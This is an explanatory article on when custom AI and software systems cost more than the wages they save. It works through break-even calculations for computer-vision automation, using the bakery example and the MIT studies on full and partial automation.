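# The economics of custom AI and software: when replacing routine work costs more than the salaries saved

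## Custom systems, routine work and the costs being compared

A custom (or bespoke) system is software, or an AI model, built or heavily adapted for one organisation's version of a task. The organisation pays to design the system, connect it to its own records and keep it working, and most of that cost stays the same whether the system replaces one worker or a thousand. The saving in pay, however, grows with every worker replaced. A system that does the work well can therefore save a large employer money but cost a small one more than it saves in pay.

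*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of computer vision (AI that interprets images), illustrates this with a hypothetical bakery that employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each. Bakers check ingredients for spoilage, and US government data on occupations imply that checking food quality makes up roughly 6% of their work. A camera and a suitably trained model could in theory do the checking. But 6% of five salaries is only about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost to develop, install and maintain, so the owner is right to leave the task to the bakers. *The last mile problem in AI*, published by Brookings and written by members of the same research group, adds that the economics would be much better for a large industrial bakery.

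### Four ways to obtain a system

A firm has options other than building its own system. One routine task is reading suppliers' invoices. Somebody has to find the supplier's name, the date, the tax and the total on each one and enter them in the accounts.

A firm that wants a custom system to read invoices collects its own, marks the items it cares about, and trains a model on them or pays a contractor to do so. Microsoft sells tools for this, but the customer must define every field that a custom model should extract. The resulting model may work well only on that firm's paperwork. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) describes an earlier classifier trained specifically for Spanish electricity bills. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 91.86% on layouts from its training data and 67.20%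 on new ones. When a supplier redesigns its bill, the owner of such a system may have to pay for more training.

A packaged product is a program sold in one standard form, such as an accounting package with an invoice reader built in. The firm buys a licence and mostly adapts its habits to the program. *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment* (2000), from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), distinguishes prepackaged software, custom software from outside suppliers, and "own-account" software that an organisation's own employees write. The last two differ mainly in who employs the programmers; either way, one organisation bears the cost of a program written for it alone. Prices of prepackaged software fell by about 10% a year between the early 1960s and 1998, which BEA attributed to economies of scale as vendors sold many more copies of each program.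 BEA's price index for businesses' own-account software rose by about 4% a year. However, BEA built that index from pay and other input costs and assumed that one-off programs bring no economies of scale, so the rise is limited evidence of how prices actually changed.

With a shared service, a provider runs one system and sells its use to many firms. Microsoft's ready-made invoice model is an example. Invoices differ between businesses, but almost all include a total or its equivalent, according to Microsoft's *Choose a model type*. Customers therefore don't need to train the model, and Microsoft defines and maintains its fields. The customers share the cost of building and updating the model.

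The remaining option is a general model, an AI model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. The firm gives it an invoice and instructions, and does no further training. Gómez and Sánchez tested two older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-small, on 2,400 synthetic but realistic electricity invoices. In the best set-up, each model was given three worked examples and then read invoices with other layouts. They reached F1 scores of 97.61% and 96.11%; F1 combines precision with the share of the wanted items that the model found. The comparison with the older classifier is loose because the measures differ, but the general models handled unfamiliar layouts far better.

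Even this required the researchers to convert the invoices into structured text and write a description of each field, and instructions without examples scored more than 19 percentage points below the best set-up. A firm would also have to get the answers into its accounts and decide who checks them. Brookings calls this kind of customisation the "last mile", and enough of it turns a general model into a custom system. Shared services can also be customised. Microsoft, for example, lets customers extend its invoice model with their own fields and sample documents. The economics depend less on whether a system is called custom than on how much of the work a single firm has to pay for by itself.

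### Routine work, tasks and jobs

Reading invoices is routine work in the everyday sense, because it recurs often and follows a recognisable procedure. Economists have used a stricter definition. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) calls a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Record-keeping, calculation and the repetitive parts of a bank teller's work met this definition. Deciphering scrawled handwriting on a cheque did not, because nobody could write down the rules people use to do it. Models that learn from examples have since overcome much of that difficulty, so the everyday meaning is now more useful.

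The paper's more lasting contribution was to treat a job as a set of tasks, the separate activities that one person is paid to do. Autor and his co-authors matched US job descriptions to employment data for 1960 to 1998 and found that, from the 1970s on, routine tasks took up less of people's work while problem-solving and communication took up more. The change was concentrated in the industries that were computerising fastest. Much of it happened within occupations whose names stayed the same, so counting job titles would not have shown it.

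Automating a task does not necessarily save the wages paid for it, because employers hire people for whole jobs. In the bakery, five bakers each spend 6% of their time on inspection, which adds up to three-tenths of one baker's time. No baker works solely as an inspector, so the $14,000 is saved only if the owner can trim hours or avoid hiring someone later.

A machine does not need to copy everything a worker does. Autor and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took over many of bank tellers' functions even though they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation.

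In their formal model, the falling price of computing drives the replacement of routine labour, and firms can buy any amount of computing at the market price per unit. This simplification is reasonable for studying a whole economy over four decades, but it does not describe a custom system. Most of the cost of a custom system comes in one lump, so the bakery cannot buy three-tenths of a worker's worth of machine vision at three-tenths of the price.

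### Exposure and profitability

Many estimates of how AI will affect work measure "exposure". In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) count a task as exposed if an AI system could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. They warn that exposure is not the same as displacement or adoption, and is not a forecast of wages. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) defines exposure similarly, as the working time that current technology could save. Both definitions are based on time saved and do not include prices.

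The missing price matters most where a general model cannot do the job alone. The standard ratings date from 2023, when Eloundou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 classify the tasks in a US government database. GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in classes where speeding up the work would require extra software, deeper integration or the ability to interpret images. The number of workers counted as exposed depends on how much weight those tasks get. Mouchel and colleagues calculated that with no weight, 5.5 million US workers are in occupations that score above one half on the exposure scale. The figure is 36.2 million with half weight, the usual convention, and 74.1 million with full weight. They argue that no data can settle the right weight, but much of that range depends on software that someone would still have to build and pay for.

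Some researchers include the price of the technology when they estimate how much work is exposed to automation. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as economically exposed only if the technology is good enough and cheap enough that typical employers would cut the labour they use on it. Svanberg and colleagues modelled the decision to buy a computer vision system and found that, at the costs of the time, the vision tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the pay going to all vision tasks. Brookings reports that 36% of jobs in US non-farm businesses included at least one task exposed to computer vision, while 8% included at least one that was attractive to automate.

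*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) finds that AI does less work in practice than measures of its capability imply, and that the occupations best placed to automate are not the ones doing so. Cost may be part of the reason, but low use doesn't prove it, since a firm can fail to buy a system that would have saved it money.

### The costs and the saving

A fixed cost stays about the same however much work the system does. Design, programming and the data for a model's initial training are fixed costs. Upkeep is the yearly cost of maintaining, retraining and staffing the system after launch. Retraining is necessary partly because of data drift, in which the cases a model handles change over time and its accuracy falls. Much of upkeep is also fixed, since a system that handles few invoices can need nearly as much as a busy one. Upkeep is also easy to overlook. When the US Bureau of Economic Analysis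 began to count software as investment, it left out maintenance and repair, so such investment figures understate the cost of owning software.

A running cost grows with use. For software that reads invoices, it is mainly the computing for each invoice, which providers of language models usually bill by the token, a unit of text often shorter than a word. Running costs can be large. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip company Nvidia, said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees", according to Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026). His team works on deep learning, so an accounts office can't use his remark to estimate its own computing bill.

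Labour cost, the other side of the comparison, is wages plus the benefits and taxes that an employer pays for the time spent on a task. US private employers paid an average of $46.89 per hour worked in June 2026, of which $32.82 was wages and salaries, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). Benefits and taxes therefore added 43 cents to each dollar of wages. It is unclear whether the $48,000 in the bakery example includes them, because Svanberg and colleagues call it a salary and the Brookings version calls it compensation. If it is salary alone, adding benefits at the national average would raise the possible saving from $14,400 to about $20,600 a year, which is probably still not enough to justify the camera.

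These sums fall in different years, and a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, because the firm could invest today's dollar. Present value is what money paid or saved later is worth today. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $105 due in a year has a present value of $100. Svanberg and colleagues use that rate, adjusted for inflation, and assume that a system lasts five years.

Suppose the bakery's system would save $14,000 a year for five years, or $70,000 in total. If the first year counts in full and later years are discounted at 5% a year, the present value is about $63,600. Now suppose upkeep and running costs are $6,000 a year (an invented figure). The net saving drops to $8,000 a year, with a present value of about $36,400, which is the most the bakery could spend on building the system without losing money. If the owner scrapped it after two years, the limit would be about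 $15,600. If upkeep and running costs reached $14,000 a year, there would be no net saving, even if the system cost nothing to build.

The firm adds the cost of building the system to the present value of its upkeep and running costs, then compares the total with the present value of the labour cost that disappears over the same years. The amount of work at which the two are equal is the break-even scale, or "minimum viable scale" in the MIT studies. Labour cost counts as saved only if the firm stops paying it. If a clerk who used to type in invoices now spends half the time correcting the machine's entries, the firm still pays for that half. Likewise, if the system does only part of a task, the firm still pays people to do the rest.

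### What the comparison leaves out

A system can be worth buying even if it saves no salaries. Svanberg and colleagues deliberately exclude this possibility by modelling a system exactly as capable as the workers it replaces, so that the benefits are equal and only the costs can differ. They mention that a vision system might scale up more easily if a factory added a shift, but they treat such advantages as secondary in the short to medium term. That is defensible in a forecast of how much labour firms will replace, but an individual firm that made the same assumption might get the wrong answer. A vision system could catch defects that tired inspectors miss, or let the same staff handle twice the orders, and some products would not exist without custom software.

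Computers can also raise the value of the work that people keep. In one example from Autor and colleagues' paper, a comprehensive search of the literature improves a lawyer's research, which makes for a better case but doesn't reduce the payroll.

Fortune (2026) reported on a study by the research firm Gartner in which companies with high returns from AI had cut their workforces at nearly the same rate as companies with small returns or worse outcomes. The largest gains went to companies that used AI to make their workers more productive. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may be better at both choosing projects and keeping staff. Still, if replacing people were the main source of the returns, the companies with the best results should have cut jobs at a noticeably higher rate than the others.

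## The break-even point: how much work a system must replace

The more cases a custom system handles, the less each one costs, because the firm spreads the system's fixed cost over all of them. The labour cost per case hardly changes. The break-even scale is the amount of work at which these two costs per case are equal, and the system is cheaper than people only above it.

Svanberg and colleagues took the concept from *Deep pockets*, Borge's 2022 MIT thesis on the economics of deep learning, the neural-network technique behind most recent AI. Borge found that a better-performing system must be deployed at a larger scale to break even. A system allowed to miss one spoiled egg in ten could therefore break even in a bakery where one allowed to miss only one in a hundred would not. To find the break-even point for a task, a firm has to know how well the system must perform and how much such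 a system would cost.

### The cost formula

Svanberg and colleagues add up everything a firm would spend on a computer vision system over its life, in present value. With the symbols slightly simplified, their formula is:

Cost = B + D + T + Σ [ (U + K × D) / 1.05ᵗ + (R + K × T) / (1.05 × 1.22)ᵗ ]

The firm pays the first three terms at the start. The sum (Σ) covers the system's five years of use, with t running from 0 in the first year to 4 in the last.

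B is the engineering cost of building the system and putting it into use. It is the same for every task.

D is the cost of training data, which is the number of labelled examples times the price of each. The number of examples comes from an equation in *A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems* (Thompson, Fleming and colleagues, 2024). The equation relates a system's error rate to the amount of data, the difficulty of the task and whether the system starts from an existing general model. For a choice between two equally common answers, the equation gives about 640 images for 92% accuracy, 29,000 for 95% and 8 million for 97.5%.

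T is the computing cost of one round of training. With the formula and prices Svanberg and colleagues use, training on 29,000 images costs less than a dollar.

U is the yearly engineering cost of upkeep. K is the number of times a year the firm retrains the system to counter data drift (once in the main estimate). The researchers assume each retraining takes about as much data and computing as the first round, so D and T appear again inside the sum.

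R is the annual running cost. The researchers assume the system needs one hour on a rented graphics processor for each hour of human work it replaces, at about 40 cents an hour after allowing for idle time. For the bakery with five bakers, that comes to $240 a year. They deliberately overestimate the cost, since such a processor could judge almost 14,000 images a second.

Dividing by 1.05ᵗ converts later spending into present value, and the 5% is a cautious estimate of the real return on shares. The extra factor of 1.22 accounts for the falling price of computing, which the researchers put at 22% a year. Dividing by 1.22 gives a fall of only 18%, but computing is too small an expense for the difference to matter. The five-year life is the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's figure for custom software.

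The labour cost is the number of workers, times the wage, times the share of the job that the task makes up, times 1.45 to cover benefits and taxes. The same discounting applies over the same five years.

### The bakery, worked through

The five bakers' checking costs $14,400 a year, or 6% of their salaries of $48,000 each. Saving that amount every year for five years has a present value of about $65,000 (4.55 times the annual saving), which is the most the bakery could spend on the system over its life without losing money.

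Svanberg and colleagues call the cheapest system in their study the "bare-bones" set-up. They assume its data and computing are free, so the only expense is a small engineering team, which costs $165,000 to build the system and $122,840 a year to maintain it. Over five years, these costs have a present value of about $723,000, eleven times the saving.

Upkeep is a bigger problem for the bakery than the price of building the system. Each year the system would cost $122,840 to maintain and save $14,400, so every extra year of use would add about $108,000 to the loss. The bakery therefore couldn't recover the initial cost by using the system for longer, as businesses usually can with expensive investments.

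More bakers would change the answer. The break-even number of workers is:

(B + 4.55 × U) / (4.55 × yearly saving per worker)

Each baker's checking is worth $2,880 a year, or about $13,100 over five years. Dividing $723,000 by $13,100 gives a break-even point of about 55 bakers. It takes about 43 bakers just to cover the upkeep. Between 43 and 55, the system saves a little money each year but wears out before repaying the cost of building it. A longer life helps a little in that range. If the system lasted ten years, the break-even point would fall from 55 bakers to 50.

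The study's main estimate uses a full system, which costs $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. The same arithmetic puts the break-even point at about 219 bakers, not counting the cost of data or computing.

| | Bare-bones system | Full system (engineering only) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over five years, present value | $723,000 | $2,869,000 |
| Labour cost it must replace each year | $159,000 | $631,000 |
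| Bakers needed to cover upkeep, wages alone | 43 | 84 |
| Bakers needed to break even, wages alone | 55 | 219 |
| Bakers needed to break even, with benefits and taxes | 38 | 151 |

The last row applies the study's own allowance for benefits and taxes, and is the right one only if the $48,000 is pay alone.

The second row of the table is the most useful for other kinds of work because it does not depend on bakers. At $48,000 a year, $159,000 is the pay of 3.3 full-time workers and $631,000 is the pay of about 13. A firm that employs four people only to inspect products could therefore justify the bare-bones system, while a firm where 40 people each spend 6% of their time on inspection could not on wages alone. It is also easier to stop paying four full-time inspectors than to stop paying 55 bakers for a small part of each day.

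The 6% is a rough estimate. Svanberg and colleagues had no measurements of how long bakers spend on each task, so they divided the job in proportion to the ratings of each task's importance in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Importance can be a poor guide to time, since a pilot's emergency drills are very important but take up little of the job. The bare-bones system would break even at 28 bakers if checking ingredients took 12% of a baker's time, and at about 110 if it took 3%.

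### From one bakery to the US economy

Svanberg and colleagues made the same comparison for all US non-farm businesses. They began with 1,016 occupations and more than 19,000 tasks in the Labor Department's database. After narrowing these down by type of activity, they reviewed 1,922 candidates by hand and kept 420 that a vision system might do, of which 414 exist in non-farm businesses. They left out work whose standards change every time, such as checking how a costume looks under stage lights, and work with a cheaper technical solution, such as reading a gauge that could send its value digitally.

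The researchers used an online survey to set the accuracy required for each task. They asked people familiar with each occupation for the highest error rate a qualified worker could have, and received an average of nine answers per task. For 33 tasks they found no suitable respondents, so they used the average of the other tasks, which was 92% accuracy. They also asked whether images and results were already on record and, if not, how expensive it would be to collect them. They used the answers to set a price for each labelled image, from nothing to a possible maximum of $31.25. Respondents could not reliably say how many categories a system would have to distinguish, so the researchers estimated that themselves.

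The researchers then had to estimate how many people do each task in each firm, because no public data set shows this. They combined census figures on firm size with the assumptions that a business with one site employs ten occupations in equal numbers and that the number of occupations grows slowly as a firm adds sites. Under these assumptions, a single-site firm with 55 bakers has about 550 employees.

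For firms acting alone, automation was worthwhile for tasks that make up 23% of vision-task pay. That share would be 49% if every firm could get the bare-bones system, and 88% if a single system did each task for the whole country, though the latter would require rival firms to share systems and often data. Sharing within an industry would achieve most of the increase.

The 23% estimate is from 2024. A later paper from the same group, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), gives a lower estimate of 10.8% and also allows a system to do part of a task.

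Vision tasks accounted for only 1.6% of pay in US non-farm businesses, so the part worth automating was about 0.4% of all pay. In *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?*, the business school's own article on the study, Stackpole misread the result and reported that cost and technical barriers "could leave about three-quarters of jobs unchanged". The three-quarters is the share of vision pay that goes to tasks firms would not automate, and the study has no estimate for work that doesn't involve vision.

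Larger firms could profitably automate more of their vision work. The median US employee works for a firm where almost none of the vision tasks are worth automating. A firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. According to Brookings, even a firm with more than a million workers would leave 15% of that work to people.

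Actual software spending is similarly concentrated. Brookings cites research by Bessen and Wang, who found that 250 firms accounted for 85% of private US spending on software developed in-house between 2009 and 2018. This would be expected if most firms were too small for their own systems to break even. But big firms spend more on almost everything, so the figure only loosely supports the theory.

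### Why large cost cuts bring small gains

Svanberg and colleagues found that a system's cost must fall exponentially for the share of work worth automating to rise linearly. Each time the cost falls by the same proportion, such as by half, the share rises by about the same number of percentage points.

The value of automating a task ranges from less than $1,000 in some small firms with low wages to more than $100 million in some giant ones. Company sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, under which firms ten times as large are about a tenth as common. Firms with 500 to 5,000 employees therefore employ about as many people in total as firms with 50 to 500. Suppose a system is just cheap enough for firms with 500 employees. Its cost must fall by nine-tenths to cover firms with 50 to 500 employees, which together have about as much pay to save as the group above them. Covering firms with 5 to 50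 employees requires the remaining cost to fall by nine-tenths again. The share of work worth automating therefore roughly equals a constant minus a multiple of the logarithm of the cost.

The share of pay for vision tasks that is worth automating rises slowly as costs fall. In the study's tests, it rose from 23% to 30% when the researchers assumed that a system would be worth twice as much to the firm as the workers it replaced. Doubling the benefit has much the same effect on the decision as halving the cost, so each halving adds about seven percentage points. At that rate, costs would have to halve four times, to a sixteenth of their starting level, before half of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating.

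A separate simulation in the study produces the same result. If the cost of systems halved every year from 2022, machines would not have a cost advantage in half of vision work until 2026, after four halvings. If the cost fell by 10% a year, they would still have the advantage in less than half of it in 2042. Small changes in price have small effects. Svanberg and colleagues left taxes out of the comparison and argue that even a tax of 25–30% on labour would barely change the overall result.

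This applies to the economy as a whole, but for an individual firm near its break-even point, a 25% discount can determine whether a system saves money. If the bare-bones system cost a quarter less, a bakery with 45 bakers would save money on it instead of losing money.

### How well the estimate holds up

Svanberg and colleagues tested their assumptions by changing one at a time. They varied engineering costs from a fifth of the main estimate to double, and data costs from half to double. They assumed the system would last two years or ten, and be retrained every two months or never. They tried cloud computing prices from $0.10 to $1 an hour, compared with $0.34 in the main estimate. None of these changes raised the share above 33%. Engineering, data and the required accuracy affected the result most, and the price of computing had little effect.

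Changing one cost at a time hides how the costs interact. A fifth of the full engineering cost is about $574,000 over five years, less than the $723,000 for the bare-bones system. Yet the share reached at most 33% with the reduced engineering cost and 49% with the bare-bones system, because the bare-bones case also assumes free data. For many tasks, engineering and data are each expensive enough to rule a system out, so cutting only one of them isn't enough. If both fell together, as they might with better general models, the share would rise by more than the separate tests suggest.

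The data costs are also the least certain part of the calculation. *The Economic Advantage of Computer Vision Over Human Labor* (Svanberg, 2023), an early version of the study, identified data as the main driver of development costs. But those costs depend on the equation from Thompson and colleagues, who had only 48 results from published experiments and 14 projects by IBM clients to base it on. They used eight of the projects to fit the equation and six to test it. Their data included no accuracy above 95%. About 40% of the vision tasks in the 2024 study need more than that, so Svanberg and colleagues had to extrapolate for those tasks.

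The six test projects show how badly this can go wrong. One of them, at the medical device company Boston Scientific, used 61,000 images and had an error rate of 1%. The equation predicted 4%. That may seem a modest miss, but because the curve is so steep, it is a huge one in terms of data: solving the equation for a 1% error rate gives about 5 billion images. In this case the method would have made an affordable system look impossible. The worst miss was in the other direction. A project at the diamond-sorting company Navtech had an error rate of 45%, where the paper's table gives a prediction of 1%. (The 1% may be a misprint, since the equation itself gives about 10%.)

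Svanberg and colleagues tried two other published curves for the high accuracies. They report in one place that the results did not change substantially, but in another that such extrapolations "can have more substantial effects". The second statement seems safer to rely on.

The engineering costs are also a weak point, because both the $1,765,000 and the $242,840 come from one case study, an IBM project that used deep learning to forecast demand and did not involve images. The researchers apply the same figures to every task, whether the system has to spot a missing item on a tray or tell hundreds of species apart. Real costs must vary widely, so the estimate probably leaves out some tasks at small firms that are cheap enough to automate and includes some at large firms that are not.

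The assumption about occupations probably makes the 23% too low, because many firms are specialised. A bakery, for example, is likely to have far more than a tenth of its staff working as bakers. Svanberg and colleagues reply that even if every firm employed a single occupation, automating a task would be only about ten times as valuable. At seven percentage points for each doubling, however, a tenfold increase would raise the share from 23% to about 46%. No real economy is that specialised, so the true effect must be smaller, but it could still exceed the effect of any single cost they tested.

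They also tested their measures against unemployment risk by occupation between 2010 and 2020. Exposure to computer vision and its economic attractiveness together explained 10.9% of the variation in that risk, slightly more than the 10.7% for the best earlier measure they compared. This is weak support for the 23%, because few firms used computer vision for most of that decade, and a measure can correlate with unemployment risk even if its break-even point is wrong.

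Finally, the study uses old prices. The wages are from 2022, the cloud prices are from April 2023, and the training cost is based on an image model published in 2014. Cheaper computing since then would hardly change the result, because computing was already a minor cost. A better starting model could matter much more if it needed fewer labelled images, as Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge. But the bare-bones system for the five bakers already assumes free data and free computing, and it still would not break even. At the study's rate, the $14,400 a year the owner could save pays for less than one month of an engineer's time.

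## Accuracy and partial automation

In the bakery calculation, the owner could either buy a system that checks ingredients as well as a baker does or buy nothing. A real owner could also buy a cheaper, less accurate system and leave the uncertain cases to the bakers. Li and colleagues added this option in their March 2026 study. In their model, a firm chooses the level of accuracy that minimises its total spending on the system and on labour. The result can be no automation, partial automation or full automation, depending on how quickly the price of accuracy rises.

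### Why the last few points of accuracy cost the most

A firm that fine-tunes a general model can make it more accurate by collecting more labelled examples, training it for longer or choosing a larger model. Each of these helps less the more of it the firm already has. Li and colleagues describe the pattern with a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to what went into it. Slightly simplified, it is:

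Remaining uncertainty = k × (α / Dᵃ + β / Tᵇ + σ / Mᶜ + G)

D is the number of examples, T is the number of training steps, and M is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other symbols are constants, most of which depend on how many possible answers the task has. With two possible answers, b is about 0.4, so doubling the training steps shrinks the training term by 24%. Doubling them again costs twice as much as the first doubling and removes only 24% of the remainder. Spending on one input alone also has a limited effect, because the terms for the other two stay the same.

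To estimate the constants, Li and colleagues ran experiments on the Swin Transformer, an image model from 2021. They trained it on 500 categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and used another 500 categories to create new tasks for fine-tuning. Each task had 2, 10, 100 or 500 possible answers. The researchers combined these with five amounts of data, from 13 to 1,300 images per category, and four model sizes, from 7,300 to 87.8 million parameters. They collected 50 results from each of the 80 combinations, for a total of 4,000 observations. They fitted the formula to 80% of the observations, and it explained 96% of the variation in the rest.

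### From accuracy to labour saved

A firm also needs to know how much work an imperfect model saves. Li and colleagues measure this using entropy, a concept from information theory that quantifies uncertainty. Entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to reach the answer. An inspector deciding whether a part is sound or defective needs one question if both are equally likely. A zoologist picking one of 500 equally likely species needs about nine, because each question can halve the list.

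A model that cannot settle the matter may still narrow it down. The uncertainty that remains after the model has given its probabilities is called cross-entropy loss. The share of visual labour that the model replaces is then:

(uncertainty at the start − uncertainty the model leaves) / (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty the job tolerates)

Li and colleagues compare two training set-ups. The small one uses 25,000 images, 200,000 training steps and a model with 250,000 parameters. The medium one uses four times as many images, five times as many steps and a model 20 times as large. It takes 100 times as much computing, because the computing needed is proportional to the number of steps multiplied by the size of the model.

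| Labour replaced | Small set-up | Medium set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Two possible answers | 80% | 91% |
| 500 possible answers | 35% | 75% |

In the 500-way task, the small set-up narrows the choice to the equivalent of about 56 species, and the medium one to about five. The extra spending is worth far less in the two-way task, where it replaces only another 11% of the labour. Beyond the medium set-up, increasing every input by 10% would raise the labour replaced by about 1.6% in the 500-way task and 0.4% in the two-way task.

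The largest two-way experiment used 2,600 images, so the two-way figures for 25,000 and 100,000 images are well outside the tested range, where the researchers warn against relying on the formula. (The 500-way experiments went up to 650,000 images.) The percentages in the table also assume that the job tolerates no errors. If people normally get 5% of two-way cases wrong, the small set-up is already good enough to replace them, according to the paper's conversion from accuracy to uncertainty.

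The formula assumes that people's working time is proportional to the uncertainty they have to resolve. In the 1950s, Hick and Hyman found that reaction time in choice tasks rises linearly with entropy, and Li and colleagues cite later studies of reading and two-way decisions with similar results. But much of this evidence comes from very quick decisions. A zoologist given a shortlist of five species still has to examine the animal, so the assumption probably overstates the savings from partial automation. It matters less for full automation, because nobody has to examine anything.

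### How the three outcomes arise

Suppose the visual part of a task costs a firm $10 million over five years, in present value. Each tenth of the uncertainty that a model removes saves $1 million. But the cost of the system starts at about $3.5 million, the amount Li and colleagues allow for engineers over five years, and rises more and more steeply as accuracy improves.

The table below compares this firm with a smaller and a larger one. Every cost except that of the engineers is invented. The table omits running costs, which are small for vision systems.

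| Labour replaced | Cost of system | Net saving, $4m of labour | Net saving, $10m of labour | Net saving, $50m of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $4.5m | −$1.3m | $3.5m | $35.5m |
| 90% | $5.1m | −$1.5m | $3.9m | $39.9m |
| 100% | $8.1m | −$4.1m | $1.9m | $41.9m |

The smallest firm loses money on every version, so it should automate nothing. For the middle firm, going from 80% to 90% costs $0.6 million and saves $1 million, but going from 90% to 100% costs $3 million and saves $1 million, so it should stop at 90% and keep people for the rest. For the largest firm, the last tenth saves $5 million, which is more than it costs, so full automation is best.

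All three firms have the same task and technology. The fixed cost determines whether a firm should automate at all, and the steepness of the curve determines how much it should automate.

### The survey and the task data

To apply the model to the US economy, Li and colleagues needed to know how accurate each task has to be. They surveyed 3,778 people through the online platform Prolific in July and November 2023. The respondents, whom they call domain experts, needed only two years of work experience and familiarity with the occupation. Respondents estimated how often workers make mistakes on a task and how often someone would be wrong if they had to guess, for example while blindfolded. The researchers threw out illogical answers, such as those in which workers err more often than guessers, and averaged about ten answers per task. They used the same 420 vision tasks as the 2024 study.

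The language model GPT-4o estimated how many visual decisions each task involves, how many possible answers each decision has, and what share of the task is visual. Five researchers reviewed its estimates. Inspecting a light truck, for instance, can involve 20 checks with two possible answers each. Part of the inspection is not visual, since a driver may also listen to the engine. Most tasks involve decisions with fewer than ten possible answers.

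The survey also asked how much time people spend on each task, but the calculation divides each job according to importance ratings instead. The 2024 study had the same weakness.

### Results for single firms and shared systems

Li and colleagues estimate that if every firm builds its own systems, it makes sense to automate 10.8% of exposed pay, with 2.4% fully automated and 8.4% partially automated. Exposed pay is pay for the visual work that such systems could technically do. Under this estimate, over 99.99% of firms automate nothing, because a firm would have to replace about $770,000 of labour a year to pay for the engineers alone. The few firms that can replace that much are large enough to account for a noticeable share of pay.

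The result is very different if firms share systems. If all the firms in an industry group use one system for each task, the share rises to 96.7%. An industry group is a fairly narrow category, such as bakeries and tortilla makers. Sharing more widely adds little. The share is 98.3% for subsectors, 99.1% for sectors and 99.6% for the whole economy. These figures are upper limits because they assume that a task is similar enough in every firm for one system to do it, and that bringing the firms together costs nothing.

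Even with economy-wide sharing, vision systems would replace less than 4% of all US pay, because most work is not visual.

The results for airport security screeners and zoologists, which both assume sharing within an industry group, show the effect of a task's complexity. Screeners spend about 24% of their time on eight visual tasks, such as checking X-ray images of bags, each with at most 15 possible answers per decision. Nearly all of that work is worth automating, almost entirely through full automation.

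Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on two visual tasks. Less than half of that work is worth automating, and neither task is worth automating fully. Identifying animals takes one decision with about 260 possible answers, and a system replaces 72% of the work. Estimating plant and animal populations takes about ten such decisions, and a system replaces only 12%. The second task is more complex, but there are also fewer zoologists to share the cost of automating it.

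Some of the task data look doubtful. For example, screeners watch for dangerous people whose pictures are posted at checkpoints, but the paper lists only one possible answer for each decision, which would leave the screeners nothing to decide.

### Why the estimate fell from 23% to 10.8%

In 2024, Svanberg and colleagues estimated the share for firms acting alone at 23%. Allowing partial automation should by itself have raised the estimate, but other changes lowered it by more.

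| Assumption | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy required | Worst error rate of a qualified worker | Typical error rate |
| Retraining | Once a year | Six times a year |
| Engineering over five years | $2.87m | $3.49m |
| Labelling | Price from survey answers; free if records exist | Eight people's time for each image |
| Systems per task | One | One for each visual decision |
| Jobs in a single-site firm | Ten occupations in equal numbers | Same mix as the firm's industry |
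| Options for the firm | All or nothing | Any level of automation |

The stricter accuracy requirement probably matters a lot, because the 2024 result was sensitive to the accuracy required. Tasks with several visual decisions also became much more expensive, because the firm now pays for data and training for each decision, and each system has to be more accurate to keep errors from adding up. More frequent retraining had only a small effect when Svanberg and colleagues tested it alone. The new labelling prices and mix of jobs could raise or lower the estimate, depending on the task. Li and colleagues do not calculate how much each change contributed.

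The two percentages also measure slightly different things. Svanberg and colleagues counted all the pay for any task worth automating, while Li and colleagues counted only the pay for the labour the system replaces.

An error in the 2026 paper may also have contributed. Svanberg and colleagues assumed a graphics processor that performs 4 trillion operations a second. The 2026 paper cites them for this figure but lists it as 4 trillion an hour, and its printed training price matches neither rate. At the printed price, training the medium set-up would cost about $19 million over the system's life, including 1,000 trial rounds. At 4 trillion operations a second, it would cost about $120,000. The results are unaffected if this is only a misprint, but if the main calculation used the printed price, it made accuracy look too expensive and biased the results towards partial automation or none.

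The new estimate is lower at some scales but higher when one system serves the whole economy, at 99.6% in the 2026 study compared with 88% in the 2024 study. One likely reason is that Svanberg and colleagues fixed the size of the model, so developers could improve accuracy only by adding data, while Li and colleagues also let them train for longer or use a larger model.

### Whether partial automation will last

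Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is "not merely a transitional state" and will often remain the cheapest option in the long run. Martin Fleming, one of the co-authors, told a conference in April 2026 that it is "pervasive across all of these tasks", according to Krass, in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*

Their results support this only for systems that firms build alone. For these systems, partial automation accounts for more than three-quarters of the exposed pay that is automated, though no automation is by far the most common outcome. When systems are shared across the economy, full automation is best for 95.8% of exposed pay and partial automation for only 3.8%. At the level of industry groups, systems that do only part of a task still replace 93.4% of its visual work on average.

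As the invented example above shows, partial automation is best when there is enough work to cover the fixed cost but not enough to pay for the last few points of accuracy. Sharing a system or lowering its costs moves a task out of that range. If every cost in the example fell by four-fifths, the middle firm would be in the same position as the largest one and should automate fully. Li and colleagues write that very large models would "trivially achieve full automation" of reasonably complex tasks, but they leave such models out because most industrial tasks are simple.

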